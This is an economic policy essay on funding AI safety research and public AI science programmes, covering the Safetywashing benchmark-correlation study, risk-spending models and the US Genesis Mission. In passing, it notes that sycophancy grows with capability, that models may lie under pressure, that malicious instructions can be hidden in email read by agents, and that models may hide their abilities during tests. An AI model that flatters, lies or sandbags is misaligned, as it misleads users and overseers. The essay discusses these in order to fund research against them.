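If customers want a safety feature, or if it improves whenever models get smarter, it doesn't need much help from charities or governments. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested which safety measures improve as models get smarter. They combined 26 chatbots' scores on a set of ordinary ability tests into one capability score, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the chatbots. They then compared the chatbots' ranking on each safety test with their ranking on capability. In the table, 100 is a perfect match, and a negative number means that more capable models were less safe.

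| Safety test | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally relevant | 82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33 |
| TAP | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −43 |
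| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −88 |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance tests have a correlation of about 0.82. Scores on around half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. A lab could therefore train a larger model, score better on these tests and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

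A safety property can be important even if it correlates highly with capabilities. If models become more truthful as they become more capable, that is good news, and researchers can work on something else. The correlations could have changed since 2024. They may also partly reflect that the labs with the most capable models do the most safety training, in which case the improvement isn't automatic.

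Ren and colleagues recommended tests that separate safety from capability. In 2025, Ren and others built one called MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure to lie will say something it doesn't believe. Larger models were more factually accurate but not more honest.

Correlation alone doesn't show what needs support, because customers will pay for some things that don't improve automatically. A company that lets an AI agent read its email wants the agent to ignore malicious instructions hidden in a message, so labs have a commercial reason to work on this. Reducing flattery is a better candidate for outside money, because flattery got worse as models improved and many users like it. Research on whether a model hides its abilities during tests is also a better candidate, because few customers would pay for it and the results might force a lab to delay a release.

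*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that public grants are essential for exploratory safety research, because such research has high upfront costs and much of its value goes to others. The paper also suggests requiring labs to buy insurance from a shared insurer, which would have a reason to fund research that benefits all of them.

Researchers can describe ordinary capability work as safety work to get grants. A funder could guard against this by asking applicants how closely their measure of success tracks capability, and whether a lab would do the work without the grant.

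### When science itself creates danger

Two economic models try to quantify progress and danger. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) examines whether faster science is still good if it also helps people engineer deadly viruses.

In Clancy's simplest version, a parent decides whether science should pause for a year. Without the pause, the dangerous knowledge arrives a year earlier and adds a risk d that the child will die. The grandchild would then never be born, so the expected loss is 2dU, where U is the value of one lifetime. The year of science also makes the grandchild's life about 0.125 per cent better through higher income and 0.261 per cent better through longer life. Science is worth continuing if

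2dU < (0.00125 + 0.00261)U

which means that d must be below about 0.2 per cent. Clancy's full models, which cover the whole world and allow for long delays before research has an effect, put the limit at 0.13 to 0.15 per cent a year.

Forecasts of the danger are well below that. Clancy takes them from a tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, debated subject experts. The superforecasters' answers imply an added risk of death of 0.002 per cent a year, and the experts' imply 0.04 per cent. With either figure, Clancy's preferred estimate is that a dollar spent on science does about 60 times as much good as giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

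The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less certain. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction of about 1 in 4,400, and the superforecasters' imply about 1 in 625,000. With the experts' figure, a pause is better if humanity's long-run future is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of life at today's level, while with the superforecasters' figure the threshold is about 20,000 to 90,000 years.

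The answer therefore depends mainly on whose forecast we believe and how much weight we give the distant future. Clancy trusts the superforecasters more, partly because the forecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave lower risks. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity, so the experts' figure is also uncertain.

Clancy leaves out the dangers of AI because companies, rather than universities, drive its progress, so these figures can't show whether AGI labs should slow down. But a risk too small to justify stopping can still be worth spending a lot of money to reduce. Clancy recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals, each with its own policies.

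### How much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much of its income a country should spend on making AI safer. The model starts with a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and each sum equal to a year's GDP halves the removable risk that is left. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 times a year's consumption, and gives no weight to future generations.

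With these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total. This removes two thirds of the removable risk and lowers total risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

The figure is so high because lives are worth so much compared with a year's income. Even a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person to avoid, which is more than GDP per head. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

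| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the runs. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. With an initial risk of 0.1 per cent and everything else unchanged, the best amount is zero.

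The case for spending a lot depends on the size of the risk and how much spending can reduce it, not on caring about distant generations. Surveys of AI researchers provide some evidence on the size of the risk, with median estimates of 5 or 10 per cent. There is almost no evidence on how much spending would reduce it. Jones chose a wide range of values for this effect, and nobody knows whether the true value is inside that range.

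Current spending on AI safety is almost certainly far below 1 per cent of GDP, which would be about $330 billion a year in the United States. If each of the 1,100 people in the 2025 estimate cost $1 million a year, including computing power, the worldwide total would be $1.1 billion. Even ten times that would be a thirtieth of the $330 billion.

But the field couldn't use $330 billion quickly. Divided among 600 technical researchers, it would come to $550 million each, and much of it would just raise their pay, as Goolsbee found with federal research money. Most of the money would have to go to other things, such as protecting model weights from theft or compensating labs for delaying a release. Early grants might do more good by funding the training of new safety researchers, since a shortage of people limits what any later budget can buy.

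## When spillovers justify public money for advanced AI

A government can spend money on advanced AI in four ways. It can try to build AGI itself, buy computers for researchers to share, pay scientists to use AI on particular problems, or help private labs with loans, land, power or contracts. Politicians promise wider benefits from all four, but each promise needs different evidence.

### A state AGI project

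In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. It wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI and cloud companies and to give AI equipment top priority in defence supply. Private companies would have done much of the work with public money.

The commission's reason was rivalry with China, so it was defending the project's goal, not its by-products. A spinoff argument would have to show that the project would benefit the public in ways the AGI labs don't. That is hard because the labs already sell early versions of the technology to anyone, while a project modelled on the Manhattan Project would keep its results secret. The project would also compete with the labs for a small number of researchers, so part of its budget would just raise their pay.

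One advantage of a state project is that a government has no customers to lose while it tests a model for dangers. But a project set up to beat China would have its own reason to hurry, and it could provoke other countries. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals might sabotage an American Manhattan Project for AGI before it succeeded.

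Congress did not create the programme. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which officials compared in scale to the Manhattan Project and Apollo (McKenzie 2025, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*). Its purpose is to use AI in science, not to build AGI.

### Help for private labs

The US government has supported AI companies with land, electricity and contracts. In 2025 the Department of Energy offered four of its sites for data centres. It also lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. The Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

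A contract can be judged like any other purchase, by whether the work is worth the price. A subsidy is harder to defend because its supporters have to show that the company will do something it would not have done otherwise. Suppose a lab plans a data centre that will bring the public $10 billion in spillovers, and the government offers it $1 billion worth of cheap power. If the lab would have built the centre anyway, taxpayers have given $1 billion to its shareholders. If the subsidy gets the centre built a year sooner, the public gains about $480 million at a discount rate of 5 per cent. To gain as much as the subsidy costs, the public would need the centre at least a little over two years sooner.

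### Computing for researchers

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed AI gigafactories, computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and compared the plan to CERN. By November 2026 she was planning seven, for about €30 billion in total, according to the news agency Xinhua. Private investors are supposed to provide much of the money.

Von der Leyen's main reason is that Europe should not depend on other countries for its technology. That may be a good reason, but it isn't about spillovers. A spinoff argument would need evidence that European researchers have valuable projects they can't run for lack of chips, and that people who never use the centres will benefit from the results. CERN gave away the Web, which benefited people who never used its facilities. A gigafactory that rents chips to companies at the market price would be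 closer to an ordinary cloud business, and its customers would keep most of what they learned to themselves. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a delay in construction would waste much of the money.

The case for public money is stronger when it buys computing for university scientists who couldn't pay for it themselves and who will publish what they find. The National AI Research Resource, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has run as a pilot since 2024, provides such computing, partly with donations from companies.

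### The Genesis Mission

Genesis combines shared computing with money for particular scientific problems. Its official aim is to double the productivity of American research within ten years. The Department of Energy leads it because its 17 national laboratories have some of the world's best supercomputers and scientific instruments.

In July 2026 more than 15 federal agencies committed over $5 billion in research awards, data and facilities, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The problems they chose range from the causes of childhood cancer to the certification of parts for nuclear weapons.

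On the same day, the department announced its first 278 projects, chosen from over 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) notes that selection did not yet guarantee funding.

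In October the department awarded another $159 million to 12 larger projects, which it described as using "Super Intelligence" for science. The label is misleading, because most of the projects apply AI to a single field and have much more in common with AlphaFold than with an attempt to build AGI. One team will simulate an experimental fusion machine, and others will design enzymes or radiation-resistant microchips. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures to five times its current size, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

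A funder of projects like these doesn't need a spinoff argument, since better enzymes or cheaper reactors are the goal. It does have to show that AI gets the results sooner or at lower cost than the same scientists would have without it. It also has to show that people outside the companies involved can use the results, since otherwise those companies might as well have paid for the work themselves.

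The RNA database looks especially promising by that standard. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* points out that Brookhaven, one of the department's laboratories, started the public archive that AlphaFold learned from. IFP is a Washington think tank that wants Congress to support Genesis but thinks the programme has too many goals. The Manhattan Project had one goal, whereas Genesis began with a computing platform for scientists in general and 26 challenges, largely drawn from work the laboratories were already doing.

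### Did Genesis take money from other research?

Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Whether those reports are right depends partly on what counts as diversion.

Much of the money is not new. The department's first two rounds of Genesis funding totalled about $614 million, and IFP found that most of it came from regular budgets. Congress had provided $265 million specifically for AI work of this kind in 2025, so at most 43 per cent of the $614 million could have been new. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that the $5 billion would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that total federal research funding was due to fall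 in 2027.

Some of the first awards also went to work the department had planned before Genesis existed. The American Institute of Physics' news service noted that the department had opened some of those competitions in 2024. This helps Gil's case in one way, because Genesis didn't take money from anyone to fund projects that were going ahead anyway. But the results of those projects can't be credited to Genesis.

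Scientists worry most about ordinary grants. The Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2026) warned members to expect stiffer competition for them. The administration has asked Congress to cut the department's Office of Science, which pays for much American physics, by 13 per cent in 2027, and to cut the NSF from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Genesis can't be the main cause of the proposed cuts, because the president requested a 14 per cent cut to the Office of Science a year earlier, before the programme began. The cuts are also only requests, and *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that senators, unlike the House, have proposed small increases for the NSF and for NASA's science.

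The administration requested a further $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office, including three supercomputers. Zhang (2026) reports in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that the money would have come from funds Congress had set aside for hydrogen energy rather than from science grants. Both chambers rejected the request. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that a Senate draft instead allows about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices.

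So some of the money for Genesis would probably have gone to other federal research, though nobody has published an account of how much. A coalition of universities, laboratories and companies has asked the government to increase both in 2028, with $400 million more for basic research and $600 million for Genesis and other national missions (Energy Sciences Coalition, 2026). The coalition avoids choosing between them only by asking for $1.6 billion more than the Office of Science received in 2026.

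### What $5 billion would have to achieve

If the money does come from other research, Genesis has to do more good than that research would have done. The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast.

Suppose ordinary civilian research returns 150 per cent a year, roughly what Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates imply. The benefits start after ten years, fade by 16 per cent a year as knowledge goes out of date, and lose 5 per cent of their value for each year we have to wait. A dollar spent now is then worth

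1.5 / (0.16 + 0.05) ÷ 1.05^10 ≈ $4.40

The first part, about $7.10, is what the dollar would be worth if the benefits began immediately. A ten-year delay reduces that value by almost two fifths. On these assumptions, $5 billion of ordinary research is worth about $22 billion, and Genesis has to be worth more than that.

| Assumption changed | Value today of $1 of ordinary research | What $5 billion must beat |
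|---|---|---|
| None | $4.40 | $22 billion |
| Return of 67% a year, Jones and Summers's figure for all research | $2.00 | $10 billion |
| Benefits start at once | $7.10 | $36 billion |
| Benefits start after 15 years | $3.40 | $17 billion |
| Benefits fade by 10% a year | $6.10 | $31 billion |
| Discount rate of 3.5% | $5.50 | $27 billion |
| Discount rate of 7% | $3.30 | $17 billion |

The ten-year delay may undervalue ordinary research. Fieldhouse and Mertens fitted their return to a 15-year path that already included several years with almost no gain, so adding a delay may count the slow start twice. If so, the right figure is between $22 billion and $36 billion.

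The four-part test shows how much Genesis would have to produce to reach $22 billion. Suppose its supporters list $80 billion in benefits:

1. A quarter of that is really due to the laboratories' ordinary budgets, which leaves $60 billion.
2. Scientists using commercial AI would have achieved 60 per cent of the rest anyway, which leaves $24 billion.
3. Harms, such as help for someone designing a pathogen, come to $2 billion, which leaves $22 billion.
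4. Ordinary research would also have produced $22 billion, so Genesis only breaks even.

If commercial AI would have delivered 80 per cent instead of 60, only $10 billion would remain, less than half of what is needed.

We can also do the sum without the 150 per cent figure. The Office of Science has a budget of about $8 billion a year, which over ten years is worth about $62 billion today. Suppose Genesis took its whole $5 billion from there. For the office to accomplish as much with the remaining $57 billion, Genesis would have to make the office's research about 9 per cent more productive. The return on research doesn't affect this result, because both the cost and the gain are amounts of ordinary research.

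A required gain of nine per cent is small for a programme that aims to double scientists' productivity, and it would be smaller still with more agencies contributing and benefiting. But that gain has to be measured against scientists who have commercial AI and no Genesis. If ordinary subscriptions would have made them 30 per cent more productive, Genesis has to make them about 41 per cent more productive. That is believable for a field that lacks good data or enough computing, but less so for one where researchers mainly need a chatbot and training in how to use it.

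### What private money leaves undone

The $5 billion for Genesis is about half a per cent of what companies worldwide are on course to invest in AI in 2026. Another general model funded by a government would mostly duplicate what several labs already sell. The same may soon be true of automated laboratories, in which robots run experiments that an AI designs. The national laboratories pioneered these for new materials, but IFP notes that start-ups such as Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences have since raised a lot of money to develop them.

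According to Wilkinson, companies have also promised Genesis $2.5 billion, but in the form of computing, access to models and similar help. If they value this help at list price, it costs them less than $2.5 billion. It also can't be used to buy microscopes or pay graduate students.

Private money is a poor substitute for public money when nobody can charge for the result. Companies have little reason to measure thousands of RNA structures and give the data to competitors. The same is true of some safety research, such as tests of whether models hide their abilities.

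Cheap AI may even make some public research more valuable. If a model can suggest a thousand new materials in an afternoon, progress depends on how many of them people can make and test. A government that cuts laboratory budgets to pay for AI could end up with more ideas than it can check. Asad Ramzanali, a science official under President Biden, welcomed Genesis but worried that it came with a proposed 55 per cent cut to the NSF (Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). He expects some future advances in AI to come from biologists and mathematicians, whom the NSF supports.

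In a research memo that Liu cites, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that the advantage from AI will go to whichever country spreads it most effectively through its economy, which may not be the country with the best models. If he is right, Genesis's plan to train tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to use AI could matter more than its supercomputers.

### Conditions a funder could attach

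A funder who wants spillovers can ask for them in the contract, most obviously by requiring publication. The wartime secrecy orders reduced follow-up invention, and there is similar evidence about data. Around 2000 the company Celera, which was racing the publicly funded Human Genome Project, sold access to genes it had sequenced first. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams found that although Celera's control lasted two years at most, those genes later had 20 to 30 per cent less research and product development than genes that had been public from the start.

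Some results are dangerous to publish. Several Genesis challenges concern nuclear weapons, and some of the biology could help people make pathogens. A sensible rule would require researchers to release data and methods unless a reviewer can name a specific danger, and would set a date for reconsidering anything kept secret.

Licensing matters when a company does the work, as 157 companies do in the July projects. Bell's transistor licences suggest that a company can charge a modest royalty without doing much harm if anyone can get a licence. Genesis also gives partners such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia access to government data and expertise in return for computing and other help. IFP warns against simply handing over the data and expertise, because public scientists should gain from the exchange too.

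A company that has to license its results will contribute less to a publicly funded project. Suppose it would pay half the cost of a $10 million project if it could keep the invention to itself, but only a quarter if it had to license it. The licensing requirement then costs taxpayers $2.5 million, and is worth having if wider use of the invention brings the public more than that.

Good evidence for giving outside researchers access comes from mouse genetics. In the late 1990s the NIH persuaded DuPont to loosen its restrictions on academics who used certain genetically engineered mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray et al., 2016) found that scientists then did more research with those mice and explored a wider range of questions. For an AI lab that takes public money, the equivalent would be to let independent researchers study its models, including unreleased ones. The lab would have to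 protect the models from theft, and it couldn't sell the computing that outsiders use. Reserving a tenth of a European gigafactory for university researchers would tie up about €430 million worth of equipment.

Evaluation is the cheapest condition to meet, but only if the funder plans it before the money goes out. Gil's measures of success include creating frontier models tailored to science, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). Counting models, like counting NASA's spinoffs, doesn't show what they are worth. The nuclear energy challenge has the better target of halving project times and cutting operating costs by more than 50 per cent.

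Genesis is also unusually easy to evaluate, because the department turned away about 95 per cent of applicants. The department could follow teams that narrowly missed out and teams that narrowly got in, and compare their results, as Howell and colleagues did with the Air Force's contests. It could also give randomly chosen rejected teams access to the computing platform, to measure what the platform adds without a grant.

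If all this cost $50 million, or 1 per cent of the $5 billion, it would pay for itself by making the next $5 billion 1 per cent more effective. The larger drawback is political, since the answer might be embarrassing. Many of the rejected teams will use commercial AI in the meantime. This makes them a better comparison, because Congress needs to know how much Genesis adds to what scientists can already buy.
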